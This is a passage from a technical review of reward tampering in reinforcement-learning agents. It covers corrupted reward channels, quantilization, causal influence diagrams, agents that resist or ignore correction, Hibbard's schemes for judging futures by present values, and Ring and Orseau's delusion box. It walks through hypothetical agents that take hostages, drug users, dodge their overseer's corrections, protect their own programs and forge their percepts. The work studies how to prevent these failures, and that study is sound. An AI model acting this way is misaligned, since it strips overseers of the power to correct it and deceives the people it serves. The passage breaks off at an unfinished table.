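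Cohen does not extend the argument to moderately capable agents. He expects people to switch off such an agent if it does anything that looks bad, so his argument implies that agents too weak to take over will cause little trouble of this kind.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A designer could build an agent that treats the reward it receives only as evidence about a true reward, and maximizes the true reward instead. Such an agent would gain nothing from the piece of paper. But Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already examined this design and found that it does not solve the problem by itself.

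Their model has a finite number of states, and the next state depends only on the present one and the agent's action. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In an honest state, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so every true reward registers as 1. The robot that takes its owner's records hostage also fits the model, because in the hostage state the observed reward is 1 however unhappy she is. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start.

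Theorem 11 of "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" covers the case where any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Every world then has a counterpart in which each state's true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ but the corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it acts the same way in both. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so if it earns 90% of the maximum in one, it earns 10% in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, a robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

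That much is unsurprising, as Everitt and colleagues say themselves, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. Theorem 16 is more troubling. Here at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 1/2 or more. Even so, for any $q$ above 1 there are sets of possible worlds in which an agent that maximizes observed reward and one that maximizes expected true reward both end up with a worst-case average regret of

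$$1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal S^{\text{risky}}|}$$

per step, where $|\mathcal S^{\text{risky}}|$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 25 such states this is 0.96, when the most an agent can lose is 1.

Suppose the second agent has visited every state and settles on state A, which seems best given everything it has observed. In another possible world, the observations are identical, but A has the lowest true reward, while B, which looked worst, has a true reward of 1. Only two states need to be corrupt for this to happen. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it stays in A forever, even though it isn't trying to corrupt anything. This is a worst case, and an agent whose prior happens to favor the right world will do well. But it cannot learn from its rewards whether its prior was good. The experiment with the paper would not help, because it would only show the agent again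 what reward it observes.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a more recent method that lowers an action's score when the agent's own value estimates are uncertain or when three simulated annotators disagree about the reward. This can catch corruption that shows up as disagreement, but it would miss a threat that frightens all three annotators into giving full marks.

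### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence that a corrupt reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues also consider decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward while in a different state. For example, a robot in the kitchen can ask a person how good it is for the robot to be in the shower.

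Suppose two states each have a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt. In both states, the agent receives a report that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. Both states would have to be corrupt for this report to be false, so it must be true. Without decoupled feedback, the agent sees only a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second, so it can rule out just one of the four possible reward functions.

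Theorem 19 generalizes the example. An agent can learn the true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state, it can get feedback about that state either in some state known to be safe or in more than $2q$ different states. With two corrupt states ($q = 2$), five sources are enough, because at most two are wrong and the other three agree. Ordinary reinforcement learning offers one source per state, so it meets the condition only if there is no corruption. When the condition holds, the average regret of the agent that pursues true reward falls to zero over time. Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations in a secure laboratory could provide feedback in a safe state, and that stories, which can describe any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere, could provide feedback in enough different states. They consider learning from a person's actions a borderline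 case.

The theorem helps less once the agent has manipulated the person who gives the reward. A wet sensor works again when the robot leaves the bathroom, but a frightened owner stays frightened wherever the robot goes. After a credible threat, every state the robot can reach may be corrupt, in which case a majority vote among them only repeats the rewards the threat produced. Everitt and colleagues say that limiting the number of corrupt states is a natural assumption for sensor faults, but that a person's irrationality or misjudgments probably call for different ones. They also leave open what happens when the agent can influence the corruption function, for instance by building a delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets it set its own percepts.

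If the robot asks its owner what she would think of a hostage-taking before it has threatened anyone, she can answer honestly that it would be worth 0. An agent that pursues true reward, and knows that this answer came from a safe state, has no reason to take the records. But Cohen and colleagues' agent might still conclude that its goal is to receive approving answers. The theorem rules out that conclusion by assuming that a true reward exists behind the feedback and that enough of the feedback reports it correctly.

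### Picking at random from the good options

Feedback of this quality is often unavailable, so Everitt and colleagues also use quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizing agent picks at random among good options instead of taking the best one. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, chooses one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there.

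In the worst case, all $q$ corrupt states are above the threshold and have a true reward of 0, while the honest ones have a true reward of only $\delta$. By assumption, at least $(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|$ of the $|\mathcal S|$ states reach the threshold. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,|\mathcal S|}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, which gives a guarantee of $(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|})^2$. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the guarantee is about 0.94. It falls to 0.64 at 4% and to 0.25 at 25%.

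Choosing at random beats choosing carefully because corrupt states tend to be the ones that a maximizer seeks out. Mixing some random actions into a maximizer's behavior does not have the same effect, because if most actions lead to the corrupt state, an agent that picks *actions* at random ends up there anyway.

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues tried this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, took a random action 10% of the time. A softmax version chose actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value. The average rewards were as follows:

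| Agent | Observed, one goal tile | True, one goal tile | Observed, four goal tiles | True, four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.133 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

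Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, and adding goal tiles did not change that. With four goal tiles, the quantilizer's observed reward was about the same as Q-learning's, but its true reward was more than seventy times as high. The results varied widely between runs (standard deviations were between 0.32 and 0.39), as expected of an agent that picks a tile at random and then stays on it.

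The results with one goal tile are harder to explain. An even choice between the goal tile and the corrupt one should give a true reward of about 0.45, but the quantilizer got only 0.049 at $\delta=0.8$, the threshold to use on this grid according to the theory. Everitt and colleagues say only that the best threshold varied with the number of goal tiles.

On a grid the agent can stay where the reward is, but most tasks require it to move around, so it must choose among whole plans. Many plans may collect their reward in the same corrupt state, so the general version of the quantilizer samples plans that earn their reward in different states. Its guarantee is often much weaker, and it would need far too much data and computation to run, so Everitt and colleagues define it only for theoretical purposes.

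Some researchers speculate that quantilization, in which an agent chooses at random among its high-reward plans, could discourage it from seizing its reward channel, because plans for doing so may be rare and require very deliberate sequences of actions. Threats against a person may not be rare. A household contains many things its owner would hate to lose, such as vinyl records, and if most of the high-reward plans involve threatening one of them, the agent will probably choose a threat.

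## Causal diagrams of tampering, and judging the future by present standards

Quantilization limits how hard an agent searches for reward, but the agent would still gain from tampering if it came across a way to tamper. Another approach is to change the objective so that the agent gains nothing from tampering. This requires knowing every route by which the agent's actions can affect its reward. Researchers draw these routes in a causal influence diagram.

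### Reading a causal influence diagram

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the example of an app that recommends how many calories its user should eat. The app's objective is her fitness. The best recommendation depends on her physical activity, which the app cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from her fitness tracker:

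$$\text{activity}\to\text{step count}\dashrightarrow\text{recommendation}\to\text{fitness},\qquad \text{activity}\to\text{fitness}.$$

The recommendation is a decision node, whose value the agent chooses. Fitness is a utility node, whose expected value the agent tries to maximize. Activity and step count are chance nodes, the type used for everything else. A solid arrow means that one node may causally influence another. The dashed arrow is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows must not form a loop. To turn the diagram into a full model, the designer gives every node except the decision a probability distribution that depends on the nodes pointing to it.

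The diagrams help to find instrumental goals. According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause it and the event in turn increases the agent's reward. An instrumental goal to influence a variable $X$ therefore requires a directed path

$$\text{decision}\to\cdots\to X\to\cdots\to\text{utility}.$$

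In the app's diagram, no path leads from the recommendation to the user's activity, so influencing her activity cannot be an instrumental goal. If a very small breakfast would leave her too tired to walk, the diagram needs another arrow, and influencing her activity could become an instrumental goal.

Some paths lead to the utility only through the agent's own later decisions. Suppose the app makes a new recommendation every day and can also remind the user to wear her tracker. The step count then affects her fitness only through the next recommendation, so the app can benefit from influencing the count only if that makes the count more informative. Faking steps would not help it, whereas an app whose objective was the step count itself might suggest that she strap the tracker to her dog.

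A path shows only that an instrumental goal is possible, because an arrow allows an influence without guaranteeing one. If there is no path, there is no such goal, provided the designer has not left a real influence out of the diagram.

### Changing the function, the feedback or the input

In their 2021 article, Everitt and colleagues consider agents whose reward comes from a reward function, usually a computer program that turns information about the situation into a number. The user may be able to update the program. An agent could therefore tamper with the program, the information it receives, or the user's updates.

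Reward-function tampering changes the program or its output. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to maximize its score directly. Feedback tampering influences the person or data from which the function is learned. For example, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update. Everitt and Hutter also imagine a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils and asks its supervisor a question phrased so that she will almost certainly answer "paper clips". Input tampering falsifies the information that the program receives. A self-driving car might discover a GPS bug that makes it appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving.

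Everitt and colleagues count feedback tampering as a form of reward-function tampering, because both leave the agent with the wrong function. They exclude exploiting a function that was wrong from the start. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent kept circling to hit the same targets, which earned more points than finishing the race, without altering the scoring program.

The same distinctions apply when a person sends the reward. A drug that makes her approve of everything changes the reward function, and a flattering news feed falsifies the reward function's input. The robot that takes vinyl records hostage is more like the racing boat, because it only exploits how its owner already responds to threats.

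### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, and no rocks. The reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t=\Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta^{\text{rock}}_t\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The reward function consists of two numbers, $\Theta$, each either +1 or −1. Each number has a tile on the grid, and the agent flips the number by stepping on its tile. The function starts out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The user has a tile too, and when the agent walks across it, she corrects the numbers to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

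The grid contains one diamond and two rocks, and the shortest way to them leads across the user's tile. An agent that crosses it gets the corrected reward function, puts the diamond in the goal area and receives 1 per step, which matches the result's value to the user. An agent that walks around her keeps the faulty function and receives 2 per step for the two rocks, a result worth −2 to her. It can get more reward by changing the diamond's reward to +1 as well. If the goal area has room for all three objects, the agent then receives 3 per step for a result worth −1 to the user. Everitt and colleagues point out that an optimal reward maximizer does this.

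Tampering takes extra time, so it earns the agent more reward only if the episode is long enough. Suppose delivering the diamond takes 10 steps, while flipping the number and delivering all three objects takes 30, with no reward until then. Tampering then earns more in any episode longer than 40 steps.

Everitt and colleagues define tampering by the conditions under which the user expects the reward function to end up right. Here she assumes that the agent will not walk around her to avoid her or step on the number tiles, so doing either is tampering. Someone has to specify which tiles represent the reward function and what the user assumed, because the layout of the grid alone does not determine what counts as tampering.

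If $A_1$ is the first action, $S_2$ the position of the objects afterwards and $\Theta_2$ the reward function afterwards, the diagram contains two routes to the next reward:

$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2.$$

The user wants the agent to earn its reward by moving objects, which is the route through $S_2$. The agent can also influence its reward through $\Theta_2$, so a reward maximizer may have an instrumental goal to change its reward function, unless that function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

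### Scoring the future with the present reward function

A designer can try to isolate or encrypt the reward function, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defenses. They prefer an idea from Jürgen Schmidhuber's design of the Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its own program. An agent using this idea predicts the outcome of each plan and scores it with its current reward function. Everitt and Hutter called this simulation optimization in 2018, and the 2021 article calls it current-RF (reward function) optimization.

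With $k$ as the present step and $m$ as the last, the two objectives are

$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)}_{\text{reward maximizer}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)}_{\text{current reward function}}.$$

The two agents' objectives differ in one subscript, which gives the time step of the reward function. A reward maximizer adds up the rewards that it will receive from whatever function is in force at each later step, so it has to predict how those functions will score each state, or "simulate evaluations" in Everitt and Hutter's phrase. The other agent simulates later states and scores them all with today's function.

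In the diagram, an arrow from $\Theta_1$ to $R_2$ replaces the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $R_2$. The agent might still score higher if $\Theta_1$ were different, but $\Theta_1$ was fixed before the agent chose $A_1$, so no path leads from $A_1$ to $\Theta_1$.

On the grid, the agent's first function gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. Under that function, flipping the diamond number and delivering everything yields 2 − 1 = 1 per step, while delivering only the rocks yields 2, so the agent has no reason to flip the number. More generally, a history with a reward of 1 at every step is always optimal for a reward maximizer, but it is optimal for this agent only if it is optimal under the agent's present function.

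Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this on an earlier version of the grid in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They borrowed a mechanism from the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which the player can push the words that state the rules. The rules at first rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks. A standard agent soon learned to push the reward word and collect rocks, while the agent with the new objective did not tamper. The standard agent looked better if judged by reward alone, but it was much worse at collecting diamonds.

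The agent in this experiment learned one value estimate for rocks and another for diamonds, and maximized whichever the rules currently rewarded, without simulating any futures. This shortcut worked because the experimenters knew in advance that the reward could depend only on the counts of rocks and diamonds. Without that knowledge, the method needs an agent that can predict future states separately from their rewards. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter knew of no way to apply the method to an agent that learns only how much reward each action tends to bring.

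The new objective also does not prevent input tampering, because a correct reward function still gives a high score to convincing fake input. Remedies for input tampering assign value to the state of the world instead of the agent's percepts.

### Three ways to value a change of goals

An agent that always uses its present reward function may have a different one, and therefore a different objective, at the next step. Its behavior depends on whether it takes this into account. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies a model in which an agent can replace its own utility function at any step, as part of an ordinary action that takes no extra time.

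Suppose a translating agent's utility function gives its work 0.6 per step. The agent can replace it with a function that gives 1 whatever happens. It would then have no reason to translate well, and its later work would be worth only 0.1 per step by the original function. At $\gamma=0.99$, three types of agent value the choice as follows:

| Type of agent | How it values the future | Replace the function | Keep it |
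|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the function it will have at each later step | 100 | 60 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that its behavior will not change | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | By its present function, predicting how its behavior will change | 10.5 | 60 |

(The realistic agent arrives at 10.5 and not 10 because it still translates the current page properly.)

The hedonistic agent always has an incentive to replace its utility function, since no outcome can give it more than a constant utility of 1. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that submits its moves as text and finds a bug in the interface. Instead of "Knight F3", it enters a command that sets its own utility to 1. It then only has to prevent anyone from changing the function back. In the worst case, such an agent's only goal is to survive and keep receiving this utility, and it may be hard to stop.

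The ignorant agent is indifferent, because it expects to keep translating at 0.6 per step either way. This doesn't make it safe, since it can damage itself without foreseeing the harm. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer as a case of self-modification, and an ignorant rover would expect to work as well afterward as before. They note that agents are typically ignorant if their designers assumed that actions could never affect the agent itself. AIXI's definition makes this assumption.

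Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. Every percept has a positive probability in their model, so adopting a policy that would act worse after any one percept would lower the agent's expected utility, and an optimal agent would not do it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The result covers only histories that can occur, and the agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

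Hibbard had already proved that an optimal agent will not modify itself if it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem drops this condition, so it also holds for an agent that breaks ties at random. Neither proof rules out the chess program hacking the chessboard to report victories. The 2016 proof covers changes to the utility function but not to the percepts that the function evaluates.

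Foreseeing changes also doesn't help if the agent's objective is still to receive reward. According to Everitt and Hutter, an agent that maximizes received reward and foresees changes to itself will try to remain a reward maximizer. But it will not protect the program that computes the reward, because changing that program can bring more reward. The agent has to both foresee the effects of changes and judge them by its present reward function.

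### Resisting correction, or ignoring it

An agent that keeps its present objective is desirable only if that objective is right. On the grid with rocks and diamonds, the first reward function is wrong and the user is waiting to correct it. An agent that uses its present function and foresees changes can predict that, once corrected, it will put the diamond in the goal area instead of the rocks. Under its present function, this earns −1 per step instead of 2. Avoiding the user takes only a few steps, so the agent walks around her and collects rocks.

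The diagram for this agent contains the path

$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3,$$

where $\Theta_1$ determines the score $R_3$. The agent cannot raise its score by changing the scoring rule, but it can influence what it will later do. As Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, agents will in general want to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent is still pursuing it later.

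The alternative is an agent that ignores changes to its reward function. It plans as though its current function would guide all its later actions, which removes the path through $\Theta_2$ from its objective. In the 2021 article, Everitt and colleagues adapt this idea from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on agents that are indifferent to interruption. On the grid, such an agent sets out to collect rocks and is indifferent between meeting the user and avoiding her. It takes the shortest route, which crosses her tile, and collects diamonds from then on.

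Assuming again that everything fits in the goal area, the reward formula gives the following results per step:

| Agent | Meets the user | Delivers | Reward by the function then in force | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | No | Diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Present function, foresees changes | No | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Present function, ignores changes | Yes | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

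The agent that foresees changes does even worse for the user than the agent that tampers for reward. It has no incentive to flip the numbers, so it optimizes for them even though they are wrong. In the experiment with movable words, the rules rewarded diamonds from the start, so protecting the rules would have done no harm.

On the grid, the agent only has to walk around the user to avoid an update. A household robot's owner could follow it into the next room and update its reward function there. If a correction would make the robot lose 3 points per step by its present function, for a thousand steps, the robot would be better off giving up almost 3,000 points to prevent it. Locking the owner out, disabling the update mechanism or disabling the owner could easily use up fewer points than that.

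The 2016 article lists two more ways an agent may resist change. An agent whose utility function is supposed to improve as it learns may modify itself to stop learning. An agent that is supposed to try unfamiliar actions occasionally, so that it can correct wrong beliefs about the world, may remove this habit because exploring lowers its expected utility.

Ignoring changes to the reward function has its own drawbacks. The agent can spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after meeting the user, push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is time inconsistency, in which an agent's later choices undo its earlier plans because its objective has changed. The agent also does nothing to protect its reward function against hackers or accidents, and it doesn't seek correction. If the user's tile were in a far corner of the grid, the agent would have no reason to go there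 and would keep collecting rocks.

Everitt and Hutter point out that correcting the agent may not be enough if it has built helpers, because the helpers may keep their old reward functions. They add that the agent won't try to improve its own software or hardware, since it ignores how this would benefit its later decisions. It also doesn't mind being turned into an agent that foresees changes, whereas such an agent would resist the opposite conversion.

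According to the 2021 article, whether an agent should foresee changes to its reward function or ignore them depends on whether the designer cares more about protecting the function from accidents or about letting the user change it. In practice, the learning algorithm may determine which the agent does. Q-learning values each action on the assumption that the best actions will follow, so it may naturally ignore changes. SARSA, a related method, learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, and some versions of it may take changes into account.

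Even the agent that ignores changes is safe only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions, so nobody else may react to it directly. If other agents can read the function, for instance, the agent may want to rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world, not its own future content. An agent that foresees changes is safe only if the function also carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent may alter the function to learn from how the user reacts.

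### When the person is the reward function

All these agents must be able to evaluate their present reward function in situations that have not yet occurred, which Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call query access. If the reward function is a program, the agent can run it on any imagined state. If a person decides the reward by pressing a button, the agent learns only what she pressed in situations that actually arose, so it has no $\Theta_k$ to put into the formula.

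The agent could estimate a reward function from the rewards the person has given, but Everitt and Hutter see strong limits to this, because very different preferences can fit the same record of possibly corrupt rewards. Carefully preserving the function would be of little use if the estimate is poor.

Suppose the agent can predict exactly which button the owner of the vinyl records, as she is today, would press in any situation, and it scores the future by those predictions. This removes only some of the incentives to manipulate her. The agent gains nothing by drugging her, because it scores the future by what she would press when sober. But she would press 1 today if the agent took her records hostage, so it still takes them hostage. To remove this incentive, the agent has to score the future by what she thinks of it today, not by how she would reward the agent if she were in it.

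### Asking people as they are now

Hibbard proposed an objective of this kind in 2012, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. In his design, a first agent learns a model of the world and of every person in it before a second agent acts in the world. The first agent takes no actions. It observes people with one another, in their surroundings, and in conversation with many separate AI systems. In his 2014 book, Hibbard has each of these systems talk to only one person, so that none develops a model of society as a whole.

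When the second agent considers a possible future, it could ask the simulated person in that future to rate her recent experience between 0 and 1. Hibbard saw that this would give the agent a reason to change people so that they are easier to please. He therefore has the agent show the future to a simulation of the person as she is *now*. She explores it by sight and sound and then rates it. For a future $h$ and a set $D$ of people, this replaces the first average below with the second:

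$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}u_d^{\text{then}}(h)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}u_d^{\text{now}}(h).$$

As with the reward function on the grid, the second average uses the person's judgment from before the agent acts. Suppose a woman now rates a future with good translations at 0.6 and one in which the agent keeps her drugged at 0.1, but would rate the drugged future at 1 once she was in it. The agent would drug her under the first average, which uses her later rating, but would translate under the second. Under the second, it also gains nothing by taking hostages, because she rates that future before anyone has threatened her.

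The set $D$ includes only people alive when the agent starts, because otherwise the agent could gain by creating new people who are easily pleased. If the agent expects someone in $D$ to die, her rating counts as 0, because leaving her out of the average would give the agent a reason to kill people with low ratings. Hibbard also adjusts the average so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one by the same amount.

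The simulated people replace the missing reward function, because the agent can question them about any future. Their answers are only as good as the model. The simulated people visit each future only briefly, so they may overlook harm that takes longer to notice. Hibbard admits that seeing a future is less accurate than experiencing it, but expects people in the aggregate to rate catastrophes low. He also acknowledges that his agents are very intrusive and that the equations require more computation than the universe can provide, so any real system would have to approximate them.

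### The cost of keeping the same judges

If the people of one particular year judge every future, the agent will act on their values forever. Hibbard thinks later generations would regard this as a catastrophe, and asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He concludes that the agent must periodically relearn people's values and redefine its utility function.

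In 2012 Hibbard argued that the proofs showing that agents preserve their utility functions do not apply here, because the update is part of how the agent works and not an action it chooses. But an agent that foresees the update has the same reason to prevent it as the agent on the grid had to avoid the user. In his 2014 book, he warns that the agent may act to eliminate the update from its own definition.

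*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) presents this as a dilemma. If outcomes are judged by people's latest values, the agent can gain by changing people. If they are judged by people's values on a set date, and that date is periodically moved forward, the agent can gain by preventing the move.

His answer is a self-modeling agent, which learns from its own history how much value its actions have led to and picks the next action accordingly. It values each past action by the ratings that people *just before the action* would have given to what followed. The agent then checks whether people at later steps rate the same events more highly. For an action at step $i$ and a later step $n$, the difference is

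$$\delta(n)=V_n-V_{i-1},$$

where $V_n$ is the value of those events in the eyes of people at step $n$. A positive difference suggests that the action made people easier to please, and the agent then gives the action a value of 0. For example, if people beforehand would have rated the results at 0.5 and people afterwards rate them at 0.9, the action counts as 0 and not 0.5. The agent can keep up with changing values, because each new action has new judges, but it gets no credit for changing them.

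Hibbard offers three versions of the check. The strictest allows no positive difference at any step, the second requires only that the average not be positive, and the third gives more weight to later steps. The third is better than the second at catching an influence that builds up slowly. For example, differences of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 pass the second but fail the third.

None of these checks distinguishes manipulation from education. A music teacher whose pupils come to love a concert that would once have bored them also raises the rating of the same event. Her lessons would be worth 0 under the strictest check. Hibbard's agent might therefore avoid changing people's values even in ways they would be grateful for, which brings back some of the drawbacks of holding present values fixed.

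The checks also apply only to actions the agent has already taken, so the agent has to generalize from these to new ones. An agent that has never drugged anyone has no record that doing so earns 0. Hibbard writes that it is hard to imagine a proof that the agent will avoid corrupting people's values in the future, and suggests instead estimating the probability that it will avoid this. The estimate would have to rely on the agent's experience so far, which is weak evidence about methods of changing people that it has not yet discovered.

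## Giving value to the world instead of the percept

An agent that scores the future with its present reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function, but it can still feed the function false information. In 2011, Ring and Orseau examined the extreme case by imagining a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent set its own percepts to anything it likes. They asked which agents would use it.

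### Four agents and a box

The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that programs the box to alter the next percept. At first the box passes every percept on unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be fairly sure that it does.

All four agents plan as AIXI does. They differ in what earns them utility and in how much weight they give to later steps.

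| Agent | What earns it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest percept | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes, to display the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next percept correctly | Yes, to make its percepts predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Percepts that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Not consistently |

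For the reward-seeking agent, let $P$ be its degree of belief that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, even if it brings nothing in worlds that have no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore starts using it, at the latest, when

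$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work pays 0.6, this is about 71%.

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward from anyone. Its utility depends on whether its observations show that the goal has been achieved, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose its goal is a finished translation, which takes ten steps of work, while a forged camera image would satisfy the utility function in one step. The agent then prefers the box if $P$ is above $2^{1-10}$, or about 0.2%. The threshold is this low because the agent is very impatient, but a more patient one would also save nine steps by forging the image.

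The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to output something simple forever, because a complex world keeps surprising it. The knowledge-seeking agent instead tries to reach a history with the lowest possible probability under its prior, because such a history refutes the most hypotheses. The box can show only what the agent has programmed it to show, so the agent learns nothing from it about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", because most of the arguments fall short of full proofs.

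They also compare the box with drugs, and the comparison weakens Hutter's hope that AIXI would avoid hacking its reward much as people avoid hard drugs. The reward-seeking agent replaces only the reward in its percept, so it can still see and reason as well as before. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their observations too, which blinds them.

### Survival inside the box

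In a second model, the environment can also overwrite the agent's program, so an agent using the box could lose its reward. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step in which its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two can behave identically. In the special case they analyze, the environment can only replace the agent's program with a simpleton that always sets the reward to 0. The intact agent can get a reward of 1 from the box at every step, so it maximizes reward by preserving its program.

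In that situation the reward-giver's opinion of the work no longer affects the agent's reward. She matters to the agent only as someone who might change its program or help protect it.

The agents that blind themselves have a harder choice, because they can't watch for danger while looking at forged percepts. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, before it uses the box. In some environments, the survival agent stops exploring for good because it believes a certain action would get its program deleted, so it never finds out if that action later becomes harmless.

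The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, which it needs to choose informative actions, but it gets no utility from survival alone. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best suited of the four for artificial general intelligence. It behaves as its designers intended, but they did not intend it to translate pages or help anyone. Its utility function also doesn't distinguish between learning about a person by asking her questions and by experimenting on her.

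### Utility functions that see only percepts

The goal-seeking agent shows that replacing the reward with a utility function is not enough. If the function depends on percepts, the agent can forge them.

The function can also take the agent's actions into account. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, writes that such a function could penalize actions that look like self-deception, but that the agent would exploit any flaw in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues show in their 2021 article that a flawless function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. This function gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy exactly. They note that a designer who knew the policy would usually find it easier to program it directly.

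They illustrate the problem with a variant of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. By stepping on a certain tile it can tape a small picture of a diamond to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by taping up four pictures and walking to the goal area. With $\Theta^O_2$ for the way the camera represents the world after the first action, the diagram contains the path

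$$A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2,$$

so input tampering may be an instrumental goal.

The agent plans with the same camera that the reward function uses. This restrains it from putting pictures on the lens, because each one hides something it may need to see. Everitt and colleagues note that this restraint disappears if the reward function has its own camera. The same is true of a human who supplies the reward, because she judges with her own eyes, and the agent can fill her news feed with flattering stories while still reading the real news itself.

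### Valuing what the model says is there

Hibbard (2011) proposes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent should infer a model of the world from its history and assign utility to states of that model. He reasons from his own motives. When his dogs are out of sight, he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their well-being rather than his view of them. A film doesn't change his beliefs about the real world because he knows it is make-believe.

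The agent spends a training period learning the model. Hibbard uses the single most probable program $q$, which may contain randomness, instead of AIXI's mixture of all programs. Given a history $h$, the agent cannot be sure which sequence of internal states $z$ the program went through, so it averages over the possibilities:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

The history still matters, but as evidence about $z$.

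One of Hibbard's examples is equivalent to betting on a coin. The coin lies in front of a camera, and someone tosses it again every fourth step. At each step, the agent bets on how the coin will lie at the next one. It knows the answer three times out of four and has to guess the fourth time, so it wins $(3+\tfrac12)/4=0.875$ of its bets. It can also use a delusion box to choose what the camera shows. The average utility per step depends on what the utility function counts:

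| Utility counts bets that match | Without the box | With the box |
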